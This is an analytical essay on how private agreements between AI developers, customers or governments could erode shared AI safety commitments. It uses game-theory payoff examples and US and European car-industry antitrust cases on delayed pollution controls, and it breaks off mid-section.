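# Private agreements between companies and the weakening of common AI safety standards

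## What the common standards are and what would count as weakening them by agreement

Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers) have accepted several sets of shared safety promises. Governments organized most of these, and most are voluntary. Here, a common standard is a safety rule or pledge that several companies in a sector have accepted, by choice or because the law requires it. A private agreement is an arrangement that a few parties negotiate among themselves without opening it to the rest of the sector. A private agreement between only two parties is a bilateral agreement.

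Private agreements can weaken a common standard by reducing what it requires, what it covers, how strictly it is enforced or what it achieves in practice. There appears to be no public record of two AI developers agreeing to lower a common safety standard. Most of the evidence concerns less direct arrangements or companies that retreated from a standard on their own, and these cases are easy to confuse.

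### What the developers have promised

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House eight promises, which Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) described as non-binding. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, 2023). Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) reproduces the text. The companies promise to attack their own models before major releases to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), with outside experts taking part. They also promise to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, and to publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot safely do. Other promises cover sharing information, rewarding people who report faults, and marking AI-generated sound and images.

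Where a promise mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If the frontier is fixed at its July 2023 level, these promises cover nearly every serious new model, but if it moves as models improve, they exclude a model that only equals the best one on the market. The promises last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

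Nobody has the job of enforcing them. On the day they were announced, the Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the text left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) called the lack of any monitoring mechanism a key design flaw. The nearest thing to an enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the FTC can enforce the promises. It would presumably do so under the ban on deceptive business conduct, since a company that advertises a practice and does not follow it misleads its customers. The FTC still pursues false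 claims about AI products, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, but the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to make sure investigations begun under the previous administration do not unduly burden AI innovation.

The second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is more demanding. Sixteen organisations accepted them at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

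Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, setting thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explaining how it would stay below them. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below those thresholds (AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. No one enforces these commitments either. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge in the UK government announcement, but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

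A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. OpenAI's framework, for example, rates a model "High" for biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. All twelve include safeguards for deployment. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six do both, although the Seoul text covers both. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published no framework. The company that wrote a framework is its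 main enforcer, though California law, which METR quotes, now requires large developers to comply with theirs.

Other pledges overlap with these. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, accepted a domestic set of commitments in December 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found the language close to Seoul's and sometimes identical, but without the same focus on red lines that a developer must not cross. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading developers endorsed two further voluntary commitments (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). TIME observed that the text made no overt mention of earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks. However, a less demanding new pledge does not release a company from the commitments it made at Seoul.

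### Who the other party is

A developer might make a private agreement with a rival, customer, business partner, tester or government, and the likely damage depends on which of these it is. The examples here are hypothetical unless a source is cited.

Suppose two rivals have both promised to test for biological hazards before each release. They agree to skip the tests on their next models so that neither falls a month behind the other. Their agreement reduces compliance with the standard without changing its wording or the list of models it covers.

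A customer is more likely to weaken a standard by narrowing its scope. For example, a large buyer might negotiate a contract for a model without the refusals that the developer's framework prescribes for dangerous requests. Every other user still gets the safeguarded model, and the published framework is unchanged, but it now covers fewer uses. A business partner, such as a cloud company that resells the model, can narrow the scope less visibly. The developer monitors its own service for misuse, but the resale contract leaves that task to the partner, which may never have promised to do it.

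Agreements with outside evaluators can weaken enforcement. No regulator enforces most of these pledges, so an evaluator is often the only independent check on them. A contract that lets the developer choose which models the evaluator sees, or withhold the findings, removes much of that check, even though testing continues and may look reassuring.

Governments can change the text of a common standard. They can negotiate new wording with a handful of companies, as the White House did with six of them for its one-page Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes. If the new wording replaces a stricter pledge, the standard itself is weaker. Governments also buy and test models, and it makes more sense to classify those agreements by the government's role, as a customer when a defence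 ministry licenses a model and as a tester when a state institute examines one.

### A four-part test

Erosion by agreement is a claim about cause, and it needs four things to be true:

1. A common standard existed, and the company had accepted it.
2. The company made a private agreement that bears on the standard.
3. Practice then fell below the standard.
4. The agreement caused the fall.

An agreement can weaken a standard only if the standard already existed, and this requirement excludes many cases. DeepSeek was not among the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments as of early 2025, so it cannot have broken them. A framework with no condition for halting development, such as Cohere's in METR's count, may be a poor response to those commitments, but a company cannot have agreed to drop a safeguard it never wrote down.

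Companies can make an agreement without signing a contract. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes collaboration, in which parties jointly pursue a goal, from coordination, in which they acknowledge a shared view or agree to pursue a common goal independently and in parallel. Its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. Its example of coordination is a ministerial statement from Seoul that 27 nations and the EU signed without any joint programme to carry it out. Either kind would count as an agreement here. Two companies that exchange assurances and then each quietly drop a safeguard have made an agreement, even if they never work together on anything.

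To judge whether practice fell, one has to compare it with the standard before the agreement. Otherwise the most successful agreements, those that lower the written standard itself, would go undetected because everyone would comply with the new version. The comparison is often difficult because the promises are loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' frameworks, reports commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to determine whether companies have kept them.

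The hardest part is showing that the agreement caused the weakening, which depends on what the company would have done without it. A standard can decline in at least three other ways. In a one-sided retreat, a company weakens its own policy because the safeguards are expensive or because it has changed its mind about the risk. In parallel conduct, companies act alike because each watches the others. For example, one shortens its testing, its competitors notice, and within a year they all test less, without any understanding between them. Lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials to lower a rule. It becomes an agreement only if there is a bargain, such as a company's signature in return for softer wording.

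At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. There is no evidence that a private agreement caused the delay. Each company may have had its own reasons, or each may have seen that the others were in no hurry. Under the test, this should therefore be treated as poor observance rather than erosion by agreement.

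If it emerged that the three had consulted each other and decided together to hold back, the classification would change, even though everything an outsider could observe in April 2024 would have been the same.

### Why secrecy matters

Secrecy therefore affects two parts of the test more than the others. A pledge is public, and a decline in safety practices leaves traces, such as a missing report, a model released early, or a tester who complains. The agreement itself leaves few traces, because rivals who plan to weaken a safeguard have strong reasons to hide it, and contracts with customers and partners are commonly confidential for reasons unrelated to safety.

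The transparency clause in the Seoul text, as copied in AGORA, excuses a company from publishing information if doing so would reveal sensitive commercial matters to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. A company could plausibly argue that the terms of a large contract qualify. The clause adds that companies should still give the details to trusted actors, including their home governments. That is a reasonable safeguard for a contract with a bank, but a much weaker one when the customer is the home government itself.

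Proving that an agreement caused a company to drop a safeguard requires more than the contract. It also requires evidence of what the company had planned before the negotiations began, which would be recorded only in internal papers, if at all. The best available evidence from outside is whether the safeguard disappeared soon after the agreement and whether companies without such an agreement kept theirs. Neither is conclusive, because a company may sign a contract after it has already decided to drop the safeguard, and a company used for comparison may have a secret contract of its own.

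The agreements that reach the public are also an unrepresentative sample, since they surface through lawsuits, leaks and quarrels between the parties. The absence of a documented pact between AI rivals is some evidence, though weak, that none exists.

### Agreements that raise a standard

A private agreement is not harmful in itself. In the second of the White House promises, as reproduced by Digital Watch, the companies commit to set up or join a forum where they can develop and adopt shared safety standards, and to exchange information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They could do none of this without talking to each other. Bucknall and colleagues argue more generally, in the context of rival states, that some risks are beyond any single actor's power to manage, so even parties that distrust each other may gain from acting together. A developer that wants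 to test for longer but fears losing customers in the meantime is in much the same position.

An agreement of that kind still restricts competition, which is why some AI companies have asked the US government for antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts their sincerity. His suspicion is understandable, because an outsider who knew only that the companies had agreed to move more slowly could not tell whether they had agreed to delay a dangerous model or a costly safeguard.

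## Why two firms may gain by leaving a standard that neither would leave alone

A safety standard can fail because two companies gain by dropping it together, even if no company would gain by dropping it alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives fairly exact conditions for when this can happen. The examples below help show when such an agreement would benefit both companies. Their numbers are invented, so they are not evidence that AI developers have made one.

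### The condition for leaving

Suppose n firms have accepted the same safety standard. Complying costs each firm c, in testing, delay and lost sales. Each complying firm also gives a benefit b to every firm in the sector, itself included, because an accident at one would damage public trust in all. If all n comply, each ends with nb − c.

Now let k firms leave together. Only n − k firms still comply, so every firm receives (n − k)b. The firms that left no longer pay c, but each of them pays a penalty p(k), which stands for bad publicity, lost customers and legal trouble. Its size depends on how many firms are outside the standard. Each leaver ends with (n − k)b − p(k), and leaving pays when

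(n − k)b − p(k) > nb − c

which simplifies to

c − kb > p(k).

The left-hand side is each group member's net saving, which is the cost of complying minus the benefit it loses because k firms, including itself, have stopped complying.

A firm gains by leaving on its own if c − b > p(1). A group of k firms can therefore gain by leaving together, even though no firm gains by leaving on its own, when p(1) ≥ c − b and p(k) < c − kb. Both conditions can hold only if the penalty per firm falls by more than (k − 1)b as the number of leavers rises from one to k. If each firm in a group faced the same penalty as a firm leaving on its own, no group would gain by leaving a standard that its members would not leave individually.

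The result therefore assumes that each firm is blamed less when both leave the standard together. This is plausible in some cases. When one developer drops a test, journalists can point to the rivals that still run it and customers can switch to them, but when two of the five largest developers drop it, the test starts to look optional. But a leaked agreement between competitors to drop a safeguard would probably look worse than one company's lapse, and might itself be illegal.

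The group's size, k, must also be smaller than c/b, because a penalty cannot be less than zero. In a larger group, the members lose more from one another's departure than they save on compliance.

### Five firms, two of which leave

In an example with five firms, A to E, b = 1 and c = 3. A firm incurs a penalty of 2.5 if it is the only one outside the standard, and 0.5 if at least one other firm is also outside.

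| Firms outside the standard | Each firm outside gets | Each firm still complying gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 5 | −0.5 | – |

If all five firms comply, each gets 5 − 3 = 2. If A leaves alone, it gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so it stays. If A and B leave together, each gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so they leave. Their combined gain is 1, while C, D and E lose a combined 6. Three firms would not agree to leave together, because each would get only 1.5.

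Once A and B have left, C gets 0 by complying and 1.5 by leaving. If C leaves, D can go from −1 to 0.5 by leaving too, and then E can go from −2 to −0.5. All five firms are then outside the standard with −0.5 each, although every firm improved its position when it left.

If A and B foresaw this collapse, they would stay, because 2 is better than −0.5. But the collapse deters them only if C, D and E would follow them out, and those three can look ahead too. C can see that if it left, D and E would also leave, so it would get −0.5 by leaving and 0 by staying. It therefore stays, and D and E stay for the same reason. A and B can then leave and keep their 2.5. If departures are permanent, the pair is at greater risk when its rivals are short-sighted.

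Far-sighted firms may not need an agreement to leave the standard. If A leaves alone, its payoff drops to 1.5 for a while, but B can then raise its own payoff from 1 to 2.5 by following. This is parallel conduct, and to outsiders it would look much like an agreement.

A private agreement assures A that it will not be the only firm to leave. That assurance can be weak, and an informal hint from B might be enough. Suppose C, D and E comply, A and B decide at the same moment, and A thinks B will leave with probability q. A expects 1.5 + q from leaving and 2 − q from staying, so it leaves if q is more than one in four.

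### Agreements that survive private talk

Full compliance in this example is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no firm can do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, argued that this test is too weak when players can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements. Any agreement must then be self-enforcing, and a group may be able to arrange a departure that benefits all its members even when no member would leave alone.

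Robert Aumann proposed an older and stricter test in 1959. It rejects any agreement that some group could improve on by leaving. Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain that this test is too strict because it counts departures that would not last, since some members of the departing group would betray the rest. A coalition-proof equilibrium has to resist only the departures that would last.

Full compliance among the five firms fails even this milder test. Once A and B have left, neither wants to go back, because returning alone would give it 1 instead of 2.5. The outcome that passes is the one in which nobody complies. From there, three firms could return together and get 0 each rather than −0.5, but any of them could then get 1.5 by leaving again. If four returned, any of them could also gain by leaving, and if all five returned, A and B could leave together as before. On this test, unrestricted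 private talk therefore leads to the outcome with the lowest total for the sector.

The test's weakness is that it assumes the firms outside the departing group will carry on unchanged. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, argued that a departing group should anticipate what the others will do, including whether they will split up. They picture the players in one negotiating room. A group can leave for its own room and make binding promises there, but it cannot later make a deal with anyone it left behind.

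On this account, an agreement among everyone survives when the smaller groupings that might replace it are unstable, because no group then has a better alternative. In the example, C, D and E would stay together if A and B left, because they prefer getting 0 each to a general collapse. That makes leaving attractive to A and B, who would have less reason to leave if the other three were less committed to staying together.

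Ray and Vohra also found that binding contracts do not guarantee full cooperation, though economists commonly expected parties who know all the facts and can sign such contracts to exploit every gain from cooperation. In their analysis of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay, full agreement often breaks up into a group that pays and others that benefit for free. A shared safety standard has the same structure if the whole sector benefits from its reputation.

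### One customer and three suppliers

Suppose a large customer deals separately with three suppliers and asks each to accept terms that drop a safeguard. If all three refuse, each gets 2. If any sign, the signers split 6 and each lose 1, while any supplier that refused gets −4. That loss might come from forfeited contracts or from the customer shutting the refuser out of other business.

If both rivals refuse, a supplier gets 5 by signing and 2 by refusing. If one rival signs, the supplier gets 2 by signing and −4 by refusing. If both sign, it gets 1 by signing and −4 by refusing. Signing is the dominant choice because it is better whatever the others do. So all three sign and get 1 each, half of what they would have got if all had refused.

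Unlike the pair of rivals, the suppliers don't need to trust one another or believe that the others will sign. Talking would not help them, because each could promise to refuse and then sign alone for 5. Moreno and Wooders show that when a game has a single equilibrium that players can reach by repeatedly ruling out dominated choices, that equilibrium is coalition-proof. The suppliers would need a binding agreement to refuse, so in this case a private agreement between rivals would protect the standard.

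*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) gives the general theory. It studies a "principal" who offers contracts to many "agents" whose deals affect one another. When everyone can see the offers, the principal has to give each agent at least what it would get by refusing while the others accept. The principal can therefore gain by reducing what an agent would get by refusing. If each signature harms those who have not signed, the principal tends to arrange more contracts than is best for all parties together. In the example, a single signature cuts the value of refusing from 2 to −4.

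Segal judges outcomes only by what is best for the principal and the agents, and notes that this measure is a poor guide to how the contracts affect outsiders. This is a serious limit for safety, because a customer and three developers might all be content with terms that put the public at risk. The earlier model has the same gap, since b counts only benefits to firms.

A long-standing objection is that a customer cannot buy such concessions cheaply. Aaron Director and Edward Levi argued in 1956 that a seller who wants buyers to deal with it exclusively would have to compensate them for their full loss, and that this would cost more than the monopoly was worth. By this reasoning, the customer must pay each supplier 3, or 9 in all, to leave them as well off as before.

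*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) showed how a seller could get buyers to sign exclusive contracts without compensating them. If there are 100 buyers and a potential rival needs at least 15 of them to cover its costs, an incumbent that signs up 86 shuts the rival out. A buyer that expects the others to sign also expects no rival to appear, so it loses nothing by signing. There is usually a second equilibrium in which nobody signs and the rival enters. Which one occurs depends on what the buyers expect of one another.

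The supplier example becomes this kind of game if the customer offers less. Suppose the signers split only 1.5. A supplier that signs alone gets 0.5, which is worse than the 2 it gets when all refuse, so joint refusal is now stable. Joint signing is also stable, because each supplier gets −0.5 when all sign and would get −4 by refusing alone. If every supplier believes the other two will sign, the customer can obtain its terms for a sixth of the full compensation.

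### Divide and conquer

A customer that can offer different terms to different suppliers need not rely on their pessimism. Suppose it pays each signer a fixed sum instead of dividing a pot among them. If it had to offer everyone the same sum, it would need to pay each supplier a little over 3, or more than 9 in total, to be certain that all three would sign. With separate offers, it can pay one supplier slightly more than 3, so that signing beats refusing even if nobody else signs. The other two will then sign for nothing, because signing leaves them with −1 and refusing would leave them with −4.

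Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston developed this "divide and conquer" strategy for exclusive contracts in 2000. Rasmusen and colleagues had already shown how much less a seller could pay for signatures by approaching buyers one at a time. In their example, a monopoly over 100 buyers is worth 1,000 to the seller and costs each buyer 14. The seller needs 90 signatures, and compensating all 90 buyers in full would cost 1,260. Suppose it instead pays 70 buyers in full, for 980. Once that money is spent, the seller would still gain by paying 280 for the last 20 signatures. The remaining 30 buyers can see this, so they expect to be excluded whether or not they sign, and they sign for nothing.

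Landeo and Spier (2009), in a laboratory study also called *Naked Exclusion*, tested the theory with people playing the buyers and the seller. When the seller had to make everyone the same offer, letting the buyers talk reduced exclusion and led the seller to make more generous offers. When the seller could discriminate, letting the buyers talk led to divide-and-conquer offers. Among buyers who could talk, exclusion was more likely when the seller could discriminate. The talk was non-binding, according to the working-paper version. People in a laboratory differ greatly from companies with lawyers, but the finding suggests that contact between suppliers protects them mainly when the customer has to treat them alike.

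Requiring equal terms does not always solve the problem. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, found that the effect of banning unequal terms depends on whether the agents are more or less eager to trade. In the original supplier example, equal terms were enough to get everyone to sign.

These results apply more narrowly than the examples might suggest. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) replied to Segal and Whinston in a note also titled *Naked Exclusion*, stressing that exclusionary contracts normally cost too much to be worthwhile and work only under limited conditions. Similarly, if suppliers dislike a customer's safety terms and do not much need its business, the customer will have to pay them enough to make accepting those terms worthwhile.

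### Where the conditions are likely to hold

Weak monitoring is a risk, but it does not always lead to agreements. In the five-firm example, a firm stays if it expects a penalty of at least 2 for leaving alone, and a pair stays if each firm expects at least 1 for leaving together. An agreement therefore matters only when the expected penalty is above 2 for leaving alone and below 1 each for leaving together. If monitoring is so poor that a firm expects a penalty below 2 for leaving alone, it does not need a partner. This may well describe the voluntary AI pledges. A developer can drop a safeguard on its own, which is one reason not to be surprised that no pact has come to light.

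Sharing the blame can lighten it only if people can see that both firms have left, so the firms have to leave openly while keeping their agreement secret. Suppose that discovery of the agreement would add 5 to each firm's penalty. Each firm's expected penalty for leaving together is then 0.5 plus 5 times the chance of discovery, and leaving is worthwhile only if that chance is below one in ten. If discovery added no penalty, A and B might as well announce their plans together.

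A customer using divide and conquer has a reason to publicise the first signature, because the tactic requires the remaining suppliers to know, or at least believe, that someone has signed. But Segal shows that hidden offers can hurt a firm that has already signed. Suppose two firms buy an ingredient from one seller and compete in the same market, where the price is 1 minus the total quantity they sell. Their joint revenue is greatest when they buy one half between them. But if the first has already bought a quarter, the seller and the second firm do best together by raising the second firm's purchase from a quarter to three-eighths. The price then falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and the first firm bears part of the loss. A developer could lose in the same way if it accepted a customer's terms on the understanding that its rivals would keep their safeguards, and the customer then secretly negotiated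 those safeguards away.

The leaving condition does not include the number of firms, so two firms out of fifty gain as much as two out of five if b, c and p(2) are the same. In practice, these quantities probably change with the size of the sector. Two defectors stand out among fifty firms but can claim to represent normal practice among five, and a small group has fewer people who might talk. However, each firm's good conduct tends to matter more to the rest in a small sector. This means a larger b, which makes leaving less attractive. Ray and Vohra's calculations for a market in which identical firms compete on quantity also show no simple trend. The firms can cooperate to capture every available gain when there are up to four of them, cannot with five to eight, and can again with nine.

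The customer's power comes from the −4 that a supplier gets if it refuses after its rivals have signed. A supplier with other buyers would lose less by refusing. If it could still earn 1.5 elsewhere, two suppliers would sign for 2 each and the third would hold out, since joining them would give it only 1. The standard would then survive in part of the market. A defence ministry seeking an "any lawful use" term, as the Pentagon has, is a more worrying customer than an ordinary company if it can also cause other problems for a supplier that refuses.

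### The case that firms can keep a standard

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, gives a more hopeful account but starts from much the same worry. If being first to market is valuable, a company that cuts its spending on safety gains a lead, and its rivals cut theirs to keep up. All of them end up in roughly the same places in the race but with riskier systems, though they would have preferred that none of them made the cuts.

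Whether a company will do its part depends, in their analysis, on five things:

- how confident it is that the others will cooperate;
- how much it gains when everyone cooperates;
- how much it loses if it cooperates and others do not;
- how much it could gain by exploiting the others' restraint;
- how bad things would be if nobody cooperated.

All of these factors can change. A company can become more trustworthy by showing its rivals what it is doing, and if it trusts a rival, the rival may trust it in return. Liability and regulation reduce the reward for cutting corners. Askell and colleagues suggest that this reduced reward is the most likely reason drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety.

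They also point out that companies meet repeatedly, so a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. In the five-firm example, suppose the payoffs arrive every month, and C, D and E respond to A and B leaving the standard by leaving too. A and B each gain 0.5 for every month before the response and lose 2.5 for every month after it. Over two years, they gain overall only if the others take more than 20 months to respond.

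This seems to conflict with the earlier result that C, D and E would rather stay, but the difference is whether firms can return. If departures are permanent, retaliating only lowers the payoff to C, D and E from 0 to −0.5, so their threat isn't credible. If A and B might return to the standard, C, D and E can accept −0.5 for a few months in the hope of getting 2 again. Their threat is then credible, provided they can tell that A and B have left.

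That last requirement is hard to meet. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats cooperation as all or nothing and assumes that each company understands what the other has done. Real companies can invest a little less in safety each year, and a vague agreement may not make clear what counts as a violation. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-time game, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. A developer that expects the race to end within the year has little reason to fear later retaliation. Close competition among the leading developers weakens the incentive further, because it increases the reward for a small lead.

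Trust between companies does not always favour safety. The private assurance that persuades two developers to keep testing could also persuade A and B to stop, and in the example one-in-four confidence in each other was enough. Askell and colleagues ask whether a company will do its part while others do theirs. Their two-player framework leaves out the possibility that some members of a larger group will coordinate against the rest, which coalition-proofness was designed to test for.

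Cooperation holds if the firms expect to deal with one another for a long time, can detect breaches quickly, can return after leaving, and face a penalty that does not shrink when they break the rules together. It is fragile if the race is short, breaches are hard to detect, or firms that break the rules together receive little blame.

An outside enforcer can change the last of these directly. If every firm that left had to pay 2.5, however many left with it, A and B would get 0.5 each and no group of any size would gain by leaving. Askell and colleagues give a partial precedent from nuclear power. The industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful sanctions.

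The three suppliers would be harder to protect. A fine of more than 3 on each signer would make joint refusal stable, but suppliers who expected their rivals to sign could still sign too. The fine would have to exceed 6 to make refusing the better choice whatever the others did. If the customer is a government, the body that should impose the fine may also be the one asking suppliers to sign.

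## Rivals agreeing to hold back safety technology: two cases from the car industry

Competition authorities have twice accused groups of carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that would have made exhaust cleaner. The US Justice Department sued four American companies in 1969, and the European Commission fined two German companies in 2021. Pollution controls resemble AI safeguards in that the buyer pays for them while most of the benefit goes to other people. A carmaker therefore has little to gain from offering better ones unless a law, a large customer or a rival pushes it to.

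### The 1955 licensing agreement

In the early 1950s it became clear that cars were a major source of smog. On 1 July 1955 the main American carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (1973), the companies were to exchange all their technical data on these devices through a committee of their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. The court said they also promised not to publish development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them agreed.

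Sharing patents can remove a company's reason to be first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device costs 10 to develop. If the inventor alone can sell it for two years, it earns 15 in extra sales, royalties and government contracts, so the work is profitable. If every rival can use the patent from the first day, the inventor's advantage might be worth only 2. Each company then does better to wait for another to do the work. Requiring everyone's consent before an announcement makes this worse, because the slowest company can decide when the fastest may start.

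Pooling research also has advantages, because companies do not have to repeat one another's experiments and a successful device can reach every car sooner. The carmakers claimed that their separate efforts might have failed without the joint one. The district court accepted that the cross-licence was lawful in itself, though it called the results of the cooperation "less than spectacular".

In the lawsuits that followed, the plaintiffs alleged three motives for a conspiracy, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit summarised in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution MDL No. 31* (1973). They alleged that the companies expected the devices to raise prices without attracting buyers, that each company feared a rival would perfect a device first and win exclusive government contracts, and that all of them feared a working device would lead to laws requiring its use. The last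 motive matters most for common standards because regulators are reluctant to require what nobody has shown to be possible. Companies that keep a device off the market may therefore also keep the standard low.

### The 1969 suit and settlement

The Justice Department filed its civil suit on 10 January 1969, according to *Sherman Act*, a law review note on the litigation (Fowler, 1971). The department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of hindering the development of pollution controls since 1953.

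According to Time magazine, one charge concerned a device that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft, back into the engine. General Motors had developed the device, which cost buyers $5 to $10, and the industry fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models onward without paying royalties. The department claimed that the companies could have fitted it a year earlier but agreed to wait.

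The department's other main charge was that executives had falsely called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that the companies installed them only because outside firms had developed similar devices. It also accused the companies of using the licensing agreement to limit what they would pay outsiders for patents. If true, this would also have given outsiders less reason to invent.

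The companies denied all the charges, which Chrysler said would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want. Chrysler's objection had some force, since the federal government had encouraged the carmakers to work together.

No court ever ruled on whether the charges were true. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months and returned no indictment, according to the same district court's opinion approving the settlement, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). After eight months of negotiation, the two sides agreed on a consent decree, a court order whose terms the parties accept without a trial. It banned the alleged conduct, but the companies did not admit to it. The court entered the decree on 29 October 1969, and the Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in March 1970.

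Los Angeles County, New York State and others tried to block the decree or add an admission of liability, since either might have helped their own claims for damages. The companies would not settle if they had to admit liability, and the court refused to let the objectors join the case. But it ordered the Justice Department to keep the grand jury evidence, which claimants could subpoena if they showed good cause.

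### The 1982 judgment

By 1981 the Justice Department and the companies had agreed not to renew the decree. The court approved this at first but withdrew its approval that November. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the department had failed to explain the change publicly, discuss alternatives and invite comments, as the law required. The court entered a *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) on 19 November 1982.

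It prohibited each company from agreeing with another manufacturer to delay installing pollution controls or to restrict individual decisions about when to install them. It also prohibited agreements not to file individual statements with federal regulators about emission or safety standards. The companies could still file a joint statement and say nothing individually, as long as they had not promised one another to stay silent. Without this rule, carmakers could agree to speak only through a joint statement that a limit is impossible to meet, and the regulator would not hear from the one company that could meet it.

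The companies also had to give the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a copy of certain agreements when they made them. These were agreements with other manufacturers of vehicles or pollution controls to:

- cross-license patents, including patents acquired after the agreement began;
- restrict publicity about research on pollution controls;
- assess the value of an outsider's patents jointly;
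- buy patent rights only if others could have them on equally favourable terms.

The list closely matches the original complaint. A company could not treat the division's silence after a filing as approval, because the division could still sue later.

The 1982 judgment was looser than the 1969 decree in some respects. The 1969 decree had barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission technology, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. The 1982 judgment allowed otherwise lawful joint research and expired after five years. Its opening paragraph states that the parties consented before any testimony, without a trial or a finding on any issue of fact or law. The decrees therefore show what the government wanted to prevent, but they are not evidence that the companies conspired.

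### What the private lawsuits decided

States, cities and farmers brought their own suits, seeking three times their losses. In June 1973 the appeals court ruled that the governments could not claim such damages, because they had not alleged harm to any commercial venture. They could still ask for other court orders, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). They mainly wanted an order that would make the carmakers pay to fit pollution controls to cars they had already sold without them.

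Later in 1973 the district court dismissed 34 cases that sought such orders. The plaintiffs had alleged longer delays than the Justice Department had, claiming, for example, that the companies held back closed crankcase controls from the 1961 model year until the 1968 model year in most of the country. But they had conceded that their case did not depend on proving any specific delay in development, and that the companies had not conspired to stop outsiders from making or selling devices.

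The court assumed for the sake of argument that the carmakers had agreed to delay installing devices that were known or easy to produce, but it still ruled against the plaintiffs. It reasoned that antitrust law exists to protect competition, and that dirty air is a public nuisance that needs a different remedy. The appeals court affirmed the dismissal in 1976, describing the harm as "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense".

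The rulings did not decide whether the companies had conspired or whether such a conspiracy would have been illegal. Fowler had argued that it clearly would be. Courts already treated price-fixing as illegal without examining its effects, even though buyers could still get the product. In practice, antitrust law could stop an agreement to delay pollution controls but could not make the companies repair the damage to the air.

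### What the German carmakers agreed

The evidence for the European case is much stronger. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful pollutants. A system called selective catalytic reduction removes them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue can remove more NOx, but the car then needs more frequent refills or a larger AdBlue tank, which adds weight and takes up space.

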